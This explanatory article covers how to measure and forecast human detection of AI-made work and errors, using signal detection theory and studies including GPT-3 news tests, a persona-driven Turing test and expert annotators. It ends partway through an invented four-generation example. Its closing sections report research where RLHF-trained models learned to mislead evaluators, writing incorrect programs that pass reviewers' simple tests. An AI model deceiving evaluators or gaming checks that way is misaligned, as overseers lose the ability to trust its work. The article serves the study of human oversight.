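# Fitting trends to human detection rates: the capability axis, the chance floor and the curve

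## What a human detection trend is and how it is measured

A human detection trend is a set of measurements of how often people recognise AI-made work as AI-made, or find the mistakes in it, across a series of AI models. Researchers give people the same kind of task with output from weaker and stronger models, plot the scores against a measure of each model's capability, and fit a curve to the points. They can extend the curve to higher capability levels to forecast how people will do with models that don't exist yet.

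Such a forecast is useful because it gives organisations time to prepare. Organisations that hand work to AI systems often keep people to check it, but this safeguard helps only while those people can still see what is wrong. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that including reviewers in a process diagram does not ensure they can do the job, and that training begun after a problem appears cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. In their model, if training needs four periods to take effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, an organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it will need. An organisation that knew two years ahead that its reviewers would stop catching a certain kind of error could train them, build other checks, or stop relying on them.

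Gan and Gan write mostly about people who lose skill because automation has taken over their practice. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. A detection trend usually tracks changes in the AI output instead, using a new sample of people for each model. Detection can fall for either reason, and a series collected over several years may reflect both unless the researchers make sure that later judges are comparable with earlier ones.

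### Authorship and errors

*Authorship detection* is judging whether a person or an AI system produced a piece of work, as when someone reads a guidebook bought online and suspects that a chatbot wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies such suspicions in Amazon reviews. *Error detection* is finding a flaw in a piece of work, or judging that it has one, as when a bookkeeper checks an AI-prepared tax return for a wrong sum. The bookkeeper may already know that an AI prepared the return.

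People can be bad at recognizing AI authorship but decent at detecting errors in the same text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, participants judged both where a text came from and whether it was true. For truthful AI-written texts, they identified the origin correctly 44.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and judged the truthfulness correctly 65.8% of the time. For false AI-written texts, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. These numbers don't carry over to professional checking, because judging whether a news item is fake is somewhat different from, for example, finding a bug in a program. They do show that a fall in authorship detection is poor evidence about error detection.

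### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose people judge items one at a time, either flagging each item or letting it pass. Some items are AI-made (or flawed), and the rest are human-made (or sound). Two numbers describe the result completely. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of AI-made or flawed items that people flag. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of human-made or sound items that people flag.

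*Accuracy* is the share of all judgements that are correct, over both kinds of item. If a fraction p of the items is AI-made or flawed, then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, so a person who flags both kinds equally often scores 50%. With other mixtures, accuracy can be very misleading. If one item in a hundred is flawed, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but finds no flaws.

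Hit rate and accuracy share a further problem, which is that both depend on how readily the judge flags items as well as on how well the judge tells them apart. Psychologists studying perception met this problem decades ago and addressed it with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a practical guide to the theory, with applications from lie detection to industrial inspection. In the theory, every item produces some amount of suspicion in the judge. AI-made items produce more of it on average, but the amounts vary, and the two ranges overlap. The judge flags an item when suspicion passes a certain level, the *criterion*. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the judge has to tell the two kinds of item apart better, so that the ranges overlap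 less.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two average levels of suspicion, in standard deviations. For items judged singly,

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Any spreadsheet has it. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the items apart at all. The usual measure of the criterion uses the same two ingredients:

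c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Here zero means no leaning either way. A positive c means reluctance to flag, and a negative c means readiness to flag.

Two reviewers each check 100 flawed reports and 100 sound ones. Both flag 80 of the flawed reports, but Reviewer A also flags 20 sound reports and Reviewer B flags 60. A manager who counts only caught errors would rate them equal, but d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for A and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 for B. B flags 140 of the 200 reports and A flags 100, so much of B's hit rate comes from a greater readiness to flag.

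Accuracy separates Reviewer A from B, but it can also fail. Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias*, a teaching handout from the University of Birmingham, compares imaginary doctors who perform exactly like Reviewer A with a tumour-recognising program that flags 98% of the X-rays with tumours and 38% of those without. Both are 80% accurate, but the program has the higher d′ because accuracy understates sensitivity whenever the judge favours one answer.

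| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Reviewer B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Georgeson's program | 98% | 38% | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |

This matters for a trend because the criterion can change while sensitivity stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to flag them. Remedies for that would not help inspectors whose sensitivity had dropped. In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers who accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no added skill. Both pairs of figures give a d′ of about 0.86. Someone who plotted only the hit rate would report that detection had more than doubled. Hit rates for authorship detection could rise in the same way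 if the public became more suspicious of everything it read between one model and the next.

d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal distribution for both kinds of item, with the same spread, and simple yes-or-no answers give no way of checking this. Graded answers do ("certainly AI", "probably AI" and so on). The formula also breaks down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, since z is then infinite, and that happens easily when each judge sees only a handful of flawed items. One common repair adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before computing the rates.

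### Forced choice

A researcher can also take the criterion out of the task. In a *forced choice* the judge sees two items side by side, knows that one of them is AI-made or flawed, and must say which. A general readiness to flag no longer helps, because the judge has to pick exactly one. Guessing gives 50%. The formula is

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

The √2 is there because the judge now compares two uncertain impressions. Their average difference is still d′, but the difference varies √2 times as much as a single impression does. The same percentage therefore stands for different sensitivities in the two designs. A score of 76% means a d′ of about 1.0 in a forced choice. On single items, half of each kind, it means about 1.4 if the judges have no bias toward either answer, because the formula there is 2 × z(accuracy). Georgeson warns that people often mistake single-item tests for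 forced choices because the judge has to choose between two answers. The number of items presented together, not the number of possible answers, determines which design it is.

Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, report from earlier work on perception that, for the same number of trials, threshold estimates from forced choices vary about two to four times as much as those from yes-or-no tasks. Forced choice also poorly matches real checking, because a reviewer seldom has a sound copy of the document to compare with the flawed one.

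The error-detection study *EduPanel* (2026) allows a check of one formula against the other. Experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of the judgements. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. The c reflects a high bar for rejection, which is part of why the experts missed more than half of the errors. The researchers set that bar by counting only low agreement ratings as a catch. They also report that a planted error received lower agreement than a correct judgement 77% of the time. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the experts would have scored the same 77% in a forced choice. The forced-choice formula converts it to a d′ of 1.04, reasonably close to 1.13.

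Experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. So if researchers planted large errors in one model's work and small ones in the next model's, the detection rate would fall even if nothing about the models or the people had changed.

### The GPT-3 news-article study

A trend requires several models, the same task for each, and judges drawn in the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3, reports a study of authorship detection that meets these requirements. The models are now outdated, but the data are still useful for working through the choices in a fit, because they cover eight models of one family and people's scores range most of the way from good to chance level.

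The researchers took 25 articles from the news site newser.com, averaging about 215 words. They gave each model the title and subtitle of every article and had it write five versions of the body. A program kept the version closest in length to the human article, so nobody could pick the best-written one by hand. For each model, they recruited about 80 people in the United States through an online platform and excluded between 5 and 24 who failed a check question. Every participant judged 25 articles one at a time, 12 or 13 of them machine-written. The quiz had two versions, and each article appeared in its human form in one and its machine form in the other. The five answers ran from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

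To check whether participants were paying attention, the experiment also included deliberately bad articles as a control. These came from a small model with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size), which wrote without any context and with extra randomness.

| Model size (parameters) | Judges after exclusions | Accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" | d′ if judges had no leaning |
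|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (160M) | 69 | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% | 2.16 |
| 125M | 73 | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% | 1.41 |
| 350M | 73 | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% | 0.56 |
| 760M | 57 | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% | 0.94 |
| 1.3B | 65 | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% | 0.61 |
| 2.7B | 69 | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% | 0.61 |
| 6.7B | 71 | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% | 0.51 |
| 13B | 68 | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% | 0.25 |
| 175B | 71 | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% | 0.10 |

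The last column is calculated from the accuracies as 2 × z(accuracy). Brown and colleagues' results table gives one accuracy per model and does not split it into hits and false alarms, so the criterion is unknown. If participants leaned towards "human" or "machine", the true sensitivities were somewhat higher.

Accuracy falls as the models grow, but unevenly. Most of the drop comes in the single step from 125M to 350M, and people recognised the 760M model's articles more often than the 350M model's. Different people judged each model, and the check question excluded 24 of the 81 people in the 760M group, so differences between the groups may explain some of this unevenness. The intervals in the table account for variation among participants but not for the choice of articles, which can matter a lot. Participants judged the largest model's most deceptive article correctly only 12% of the time.

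Brown and colleagues calculated accuracy as the share of correct answers among those in which a participant committed to "human" or "machine", leaving out "I don't know" answers. Abstentions rose from 4.9% for the smallest model to 7.8% for the largest, though with a peak at 760M. In terms of signal detection, as Lesmes and colleagues set it out, a person who may answer "not sure" has a strict criterion for "yes" and a lax one for "no", and abstains in between. The published accuracies therefore leave out the cases in which people felt least certain. Scoring every abstention as a coin toss lowers the smallest model's figure from 76% to about 75% and leaves the largest model's at 52%. The effect is small here, but it would not be in a study where a third of the answers were "don't know".

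Lack of effort does not seem to explain the fall, since participants spent more time per article as the models grew. Longer texts did not help either. In a follow-up with news articles of about 500 words, accuracy was 88% for the control and again 52% for the 175B model.

A new study of ordinary readers judging short news texts would probably find no slope to fit. *Can Humans Tell? (2026)* tested news text from six more recent language models, and participants' ratings of where a text came from did not differ significantly between human and machine writing, or between models. However, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which people who use language models daily for their own writing recognised AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy, so a trend describes only the group of judges it was measured on.

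### Floor, axis and curve

Forecasting from the eight GPT-3 accuracies requires three choices that the data do not determine. One is the *floor*, the value that the measure approaches as people lose the ability to tell items apart. When half the articles are machine-written, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so 50% is the natural candidate. This reasoning does not support a 50% floor for the hit rate in error detection, because people who notice nothing may flag nothing.

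The *capability axis* is the quantity that orders the models from left to right. Brown and colleagues used the number of parameters, which grows 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Training compute or a benchmark score would space the same models differently. Release date would put all eight at the same point, since they appeared in the same paper.

The remaining choice is the *functional form*, the type of curve. Brown and colleagues drew a power law, but a logistic curve or a straight line could also pass near most of these points. The three would diverge beyond the 175B model, where the forecast is made.

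## Whether authorship detection stops at chance

As AI-made work comes to resemble human work, people find it harder to tell the two apart. Once they see no difference, the hit rate H equals the false-alarm rate F, and accuracy on an equal mixture of items is 50%, whether people flag a tenth of the items or nine tenths. This 50% is the *chance floor*, and the GPT-3 accuracies, which end at 52%, seem to approach it.

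The figure depends on the mixture of items, though. If a share p of the items is AI-made and people flag a share f of everything without being able to tell the kinds apart, then

accuracy at the floor = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Suppose one article in ten is machine-written. Readers who can't tell which ones are will be right 50% of the time if they flag half of the articles at random, 82% if they flag a tenth, and 90% if they flag none. In a test like this, accuracy could drop from 90% to 82% between two models just because readers had begun to flag a few articles at random. So a fixed floor for accuracy makes sense only when half the items are AI-made. Sensitivity (d′) doesn't have this problem, since it is zero whenever H equals F.

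In a forced choice, the chance floor depends on how many items the judge chooses among. A judge who guesses which one text is AI-written will be right 50% of the time with two texts, 33% with three and 25% with four. Adding points to a rating scale does not lower the floor, so a guesser on the GPT-3 study's five-point scale would still have been right half the time. An "I don't know" option does lower it if the researchers count that answer as an error. For the largest GPT-3 model, 7.8% of answers were "I don't know", so counting them as errors would have put the floor at 46%. Brown and colleagues avoided this by leaving those answers out.

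### The floor for a hit rate

Many studies report only the hit rate, the share of AI-made items that people recognised. As detection gets harder, this rate falls towards the false-alarm rate, the share of human work that people wrongly flag as AI, so comparing it with 50% is wrong. People who flag 10% of human work will flag about 10% of AI work once they can't tell them apart, and people who flag 70% of human work will flag about 70%.

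Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, report a hit rate that looks startling without this comparison. They showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Half were photographs, and the other half came from five image generators, with five images from each. Participants recognised only 29% of the FLUX.1-dev images as AI-generated.

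The participants also correctly judged only 14.78 of 25 photographs on average, so they flagged about 41% of real photographs as AI-generated. That 41% is the chance floor for all five hit rates. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, and the accuracy column shows what participants would have scored on an equal mixture of photographs and that generator's images.

| Generator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (same photographs) | Accuracy on an equal mixture | d′ |
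|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 87% | 41% | 73% | 1.34 |
| Playground v2 | 83% | 41% | 71% | 1.17 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% | 41% | 67% | 0.88 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% | 41% | 64% | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% | 41% | 44% | −0.32 |

So the result for FLUX.1-dev is below chance, but by much less than it appears from the 29% alone. If the participants had flagged only 20% of the photographs, 29% would have been above chance.

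It is also doubtful that the shortfall is real. It rests on five images that the researchers picked from the generator's output, and some images fool people far more than others. The published standard deviation for FLUX.1-dev is about 18 points, which seems to describe the spread between its images. With only five images, a rough 95% interval for the generator's average hit rate runs from 7% to 51%, and 41% is well inside it. More participants would not have helped much, because judgements of the same image are so similar. Högemann and colleagues estimate that their 5,200 judgements hold about as much information as 197 independent ones.

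The 44.6% and 12% in the previous section are both hit rates. The 44.6%, from *Interrupting the Chain*, is for truthful AI-written texts, so comparing it with chance requires knowing how often the participants flagged truthful human texts. The 12% is for a single item, the most deceptive GPT-3 article. It is probably far below the false-alarm rate, since readers with no leaning either way would have flagged nearly half of the human articles, but Brown and colleagues' results table doesn't give that rate.

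### How accuracy can fall below 50%

Brown and colleagues noted that accuracy in their test could drop below 50% if people found a model's text more impressive than human text. When half the samples are human and half are AI, accuracy is below 50% whenever people flag human work as AI more often than they flag AI work.

Accuracy that stays below 50% over many judges and items is a sign that people perceive a difference between the two kinds of text but attach the wrong label to it. Suppose an interrogator picks the wrong text in 73 of 100 pairs. Reversing every answer would make 73 of them right, so the answers must carry information about which text is which. That information can only have come from a difference the interrogator noticed, consciously or not, because someone who noticed nothing would be wrong about half the time. In terms of d′, the size of the number still measures how well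 people separate the two kinds, and the minus sign indicates that they swapped the labels.

Researchers have found this with faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites several studies in which people rated synthetic faces as more realistic than real ones, an effect called *AI hyperrealism*. It reports Miller and colleagues' explanation that synthetic faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real faces, and that people take these qualities as signs that a face is real. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, gives the same explanation in more general terms, saying that people mistake features typical of AI content for signs that the content is real.

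The effect does not extend to every medium. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did not find it for voices, and contrasts them with faces, where people label AI-generated images "human" more often than they do photographs of actual humans. A forecaster can't assume from the results for faces that text or audio will show the same effect.

### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

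The clearest below-chance result for text comes from conversations. In a Turing test, a human interrogator exchanges messages with partners and tries to identify the machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators talk to two partners at once, one human and one AI system, each trying to convince the interrogator that it was the human. Each verdict was therefore a forced choice between the two.

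They had good reason to prefer it, because interrogators with two partners on the screen have to pick one as the human. In earlier work with a single partner per conversation, people took GPT-4o, instructed to play a particular character, for a human 77% of the time. This is a hit rate of 23%, and it has the same weakness as the 29% for FLUX.1-dev, because some interrogators may call nearly everyone human.

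The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human partner. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

The AI systems were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. In the plain version, the model was told that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and was given facts about the game and recent news. The *persona* version added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture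 and uses slang.

Jones and Bergen report a *win rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Interrogator accuracy is 100% minus the win rate, so a win rate of 73% means an accuracy of 27%. The d′ values below come from the forced-choice formula.

| AI system | Win rate | Interrogator accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |
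| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.5, plain instructions | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain instructions | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 69% of games with undergraduates and 76% with Prolific workers, both significantly above 50%, so its result is hard to explain as bad luck. Inattention doesn't explain it either, because inattentive interrogators would score near 50% against every system, and the same pool correctly identified the human 77% of the time against ELIZA. The result for LLaMa with the persona depended on the judges. It won 65% of games with Prolific workers, significantly more than half, but 45% with undergraduates, which is not distinguishable from chance.

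Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games that always lasted 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of games, for an interrogator accuracy of 41%, which is only marginally below chance after correction for multiple tests. LLaMa won 56%, not significantly more than half, and ELIZA won 17%. The longer games confirm that people did no better than chance against the two language models, but give weaker support to the idea that people do much worse than chance.

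Interrogators cannot observe directly whether a partner is human. Jones and Bergen suggest that they instead compare each partner with their own ideas of what people and AI systems are like, so a machine can seem more human than a real person by fitting their idea of people better. For example, ELIZA won occasionally, and some interrogators picked it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The language model was told to act like a 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human partners had no character to play. Jones and Bergen think the humans might have matched the model if they had been given the same instruction.

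The persona affects accuracy enough to distort a trend. People's accuracy against the same GPT-4.5 was 64% with plain instructions and 27% with the persona, a gap of 37 points. By comparison, accuracy differs by 24 points between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. If researchers used plain instructions for one model and a carefully chosen persona for the next, the slope would mostly measure the difference in prompts. The persona was also the best of five that Jones and Bergen had tried beforehand, so the 27% figure measures how well people detect a model whose users have worked at deceiving them.

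Below-chance accuracy may also be unstable over time. People who perceive a difference but mislabel it could in principle do much better once they learn which label is right. Högemann and colleagues cite a study of synthetic faces in which accuracy was 48% without training and 59% after participants saw typical flaws. Nobody has shown a similar reversal for conversations, and Jones and Bergen list practice with feedback as future work.

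### Two ways to end up at chance

An accuracy of 50% is more ambiguous than an accuracy of 27%. The AI-written and human-written texts may no longer differ in any way a reader could use, in which case no judge could do better. Or the texts may still differ, but readers overlook the difference or rely on features that no longer help. In that case a different judge could do better, and so could the same judge after some instruction.

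Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate what they call failures of *encoding*, where the text contains no information about its source, from failures of *readout*, where the text contains that information but the judge doesn't extract it.

Their texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding and explain what a character is thinking. The researchers kept only answers that scored as fully correct, so that nobody could spot the AI by its mistakes. They matched 119 answers from GPT-4 with human answers to the same stories, and later did the same with 120 answers from GPT-5 and a new set of human answers. Each judge read one story and one pair of answers, made one choice and explained it. Half the judges had to pick the AI answer and the other half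 the human answer. There were 3,824 human judges, 1,904 for GPT-4 and 1,920 for GPT-5.

| Task | d′ against GPT-4 (95% interval) | d′ against GPT-5 (95% interval) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI answer | 1.36 (1.18–1.53) | 0.77 (0.54–0.99) | 75% → 65% |
| Pick the human answer | 1.10 (0.93–1.28) | 0.27 (0.07–0.48) | 71% → 55% |

These d′ values are on a different scale from those for Jones and Bergen, because Zhao and colleagues treated "the target came first" as the signal and calculated z(H) − z(F) without the correction for comparing two items. Dividing by √2 gives approximate values on the usual forced-choice scale, 0.96 and 0.54 for picking the AI answer and 0.78 and 0.19 for picking the human one. The accuracies in the table are also estimates, and probably a little low. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers from only eight judgements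 per task and adjusted for extreme rates, which pulls the values towards zero.

Human judges were still above chance against GPT-5 in both tasks, but only slightly when told to pick the human answer. This difference is odd, because each pair has one human and one AI answer, so picking one identifies the other. People apparently look for different things depending on the question. A series that switched from one wording to the other between models would therefore show a change in detection even if the texts stayed the same.

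To measure how the texts themselves differed, the researchers scored every answer on twelve features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy and conversational tone. They then used the differences in these features to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that predicted which answer in each pair was human. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. By this measure, GPT-5's answers were only slightly closer to human ones than GPT-4's, while people's accuracy had fallen much further.

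The main reason seems to be that human judges kept relying on length, which had stopped being a useful clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than human answers, and judges used length successfully to identify them. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer, but they could be distinguished by their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. Judges made little use of either clue and still gave weight to length. Those who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at picking out GPT-5's answers and gave more weight to the clues that still worked, though only in the group instructed to pick the AI answer.

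The researchers also gave the same pairs to language models. GPT-5 as a judge reached a d′ of about 2.0 in both tasks, so the remaining differences could be detected from the text alone. This score is high for this design, in which the adjustment for extreme rates limits even a perfect judge to a d′ of about 2.6. GPT-4 as a judge clearly mislabelled the answers, with a d′ of −1.11 when it had to pick the human one. It relied heavily on length, which did distinguish the answers, but it wrongly associated longer answers with humans.

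The classifier can use typing errors to separate the sources only as long as people type carelessly and nobody asks the model to do the same. The researchers gave the models no instruction to imitate a human. The GPT-5 comparison also used new human answers and new judges, so the fall in detection from one generation to the next is not purely an effect of the model. Two generations are also too few to show the shape of the decline. But the experiment shows that people can score close to chance while a classifier still tells the texts apart easily, so a human score near 50% is weak evidence that the difference has gone.

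### Expert judges

If readout is the problem, then some people should do much better than others on the same texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found people who do, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid freelancers to judge the authorship of non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in sets of 60. Half of each set came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

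Four of the freelancers never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. Their hit rate was 57% and their false-alarm rate about 52%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.1. They were still quite confident, at 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another freelancer, who edited AI-written text daily, classified the same articles almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well. These five "experts", who had received no training or feedback, had an average hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%, for a d′ above 3.

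An average over all nine freelancers would not have described any of them, and the same was true within the expert group when Russell and colleagues moved on to harder material. They tested the five experts on articles from another model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), on paraphrased articles, on articles from OpenAI's o1-Pro, which appeared during the study, and finally on "humanised" o1-Pro articles. To produce the humanised articles, the researchers turned the experts' lists of clues into a guidebook and told the model to avoid everything in it.

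| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate, five experts | Hit rate, Annotator 3 | Average hit rate, other four | Hit rate, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 17% | 95% | 97% |
| o1-Pro, humanised | 74% | 0% | 93% | 100% |

The average detection rate falls from 93% to 74%, but four of the five experts hardly changed. The decline comes from Annotator 3, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and was misled when o1-Pro used both. Annotator 3 resembles the judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiment who kept looking at length. A curve fitted to the average would probably still predict a further decline.

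Annotator 3's last score also shows why a hit rate of 0% need not be below chance. This person flagged none of the 30 AI articles and one of the 30 human articles, so the false-alarm rate was 3.3% and the accuracy 48%. Annotator 3 had almost entirely stopped flagging articles, and a difference of one article is too small to suggest mislabelling.

The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article out of 300. Part of this accuracy comes from voting, which moves a group's accuracy further from 50% than that of its individual members. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. At 50%, voting changes nothing. A series that mixes individual scores with majority votes will therefore have jumps unrelated to the models, although the chance floor is the same for both.

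Only five experts were tested, on models from 2024, so it would be rash to conclude that such people can still recognise what the best models of 2026 write. It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond edited articles. Jones and Bergen found no relation between chatbot use and accuracy in live conversation, and Zhao and colleagues found one against GPT-5 in only one of their two tasks. Working on AI-written prose every day may teach people more than chatting with a model, but no experiment here compares the two directly. The experts did recognise GPT-4o articles easily, which shows that ordinary readers scored near chance on them because those readers lacked the skill.

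### When to fix the floor at chance

The choice of floor depends first on the measure. The chance floor is 50% for accuracy on an equal mixture, 1/m for a forced choice among m items, and zero for d′. For a hit rate, the floor is the rate at which the same judges flag comparable human work. If the researchers didn't record that rate, a forecaster can't justify any floor.

A floor fixed at chance is appropriate if the models produced their work without special efforts to make it pass as human, and if no model scores below chance by more than variation between judges and items can explain. The GPT-3 news articles meet both conditions. A curve that can pass through chance is appropriate if a model has already scored reliably below it, as GPT-4.5 did with the persona, or if people are known to mistake AI-made items in that medium for real ones more often than they recognize real ones as real,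 as with faces. In that case, d′ is the easiest measure to use, since it can go negative. Cases like FLUX.1-dev, where the score is below chance but the sample of images is tiny, justify fitting the data both ways and reporting both forecasts.

A floor at chance limits how low the curve can go, but it is no reason to expect every group of judges to reach it. For people like the four steady experts, the data so far show no decline to extrapolate, so ordinary and experienced readers need separate forecast curves.

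## How low error detection can fall

Whether the hit rate in error detection can fall to zero or has a chance floor depends on how reviewers have to answer. If they are allowed to approve everything, a reviewer who does so catches no errors and has a hit rate of zero.

### Pointing, rejecting and choosing

In some studies, reviewers score a hit only if they identify the actual mistake. Guessing hardly ever achieves that, so the hit rate can approach zero. Someone who marks 4 lines at random in a 200-line program will mark a one-line bug 2% of the time, and if the researchers also require a correct explanation of the bug, the guesser will score practically zero. The researchers also have to count wrong marks, because a reviewer who marked every line would find every bug.

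If reviewers only accept or reject each item, the floor is the false-alarm rate, as in authorship detection, because rejecting a flawed item at random counts as a hit. Suppose reviewers notice the flaw in 10 of 100 flawed reports and randomly reject 20% of all other reports, flawed or not. They reject those 10 and 18 of the other 90 flawed reports, for a hit rate of 28%. If they had been asked to point to the flaw, the hit rate would have been 10%.

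This floor depends on how willing reviewers are to reject. If they reject nothing, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero. The hit rate can therefore fall close to zero in this format too, but normally only if the false-alarm rate falls with it.

When reviewers see a flawed item and a sound one side by side and must pick the flawed one, guessing is right 50% of the time.

### When wrong answers are persuasive

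How far detection can fall depends on which AI answers become more convincing. If right and wrong answers become more convincing to the same degree, reviewers reject fewer of both, and the hit rate can approach zero without reviewers ever doing worse than chance. If wrong answers become more convincing than right ones, reviewers reject sound work more often than flawed work, which puts the hit rate below the false-alarm rate and the forced-choice score below 50%.

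A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, could produce the second case. Developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts their ratings. A wrong answer gets a high rating only if it looks right, so the training favours wrong answers whose flaws people miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two small models of that time. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-option question about a long passage, and they could see the model's argument. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

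Training hardly improved the models at the tasks, but false approvals rose. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, they rose by 18.3 points.

Some of this may be a general increase in approval of all answers, right and wrong. For programs, overall approval rose by 14.3 points, close to the 18.3-point rise for wrong answers. For the reading questions with the first reward, overall approval rose by only 6.0 points, against 24.1 for wrong answers. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that approval rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

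The researchers had seen that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. The model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The study compares a model before and after one kind of training, not different model generations, but it shows that detection can drop by 24 points while capability stays flat.

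Stronger models can also argue more persuasively. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a language model argued for one answer to a question, which was the wrong answer half the time. When the model was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate. Their accuracy need not have fallen below chance, because a judge who always agreed with the model would catch no wrong answers but still be right half the time.

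Persuasion matters less when people can check an answer independently, but trying to check is not always enough. In one study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a GPT-4 model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Polished presentation may contribute, since *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. In Recchia and colleagues' other study, seeing arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong. Hit rates below the false-alarm rate are most plausible when a model has learned from human approval, presents only its own side, and answers questions that the reviewer can't check quickly.

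### An invented example with four generations

In this invented example, reviewers accept or reject work from four successive model generations. They reject 72%, 58%, 44% and 33% of the flawed items, and 20% of the sound items from each generation.

One forecaster fits a logistic curve with no floor above zero, so the log-odds of a hit fall by the same amount each generation. Another assumes that the hit rate decays exponentially towards 20%, with the part above 20% shrinking by about 37% each generation.

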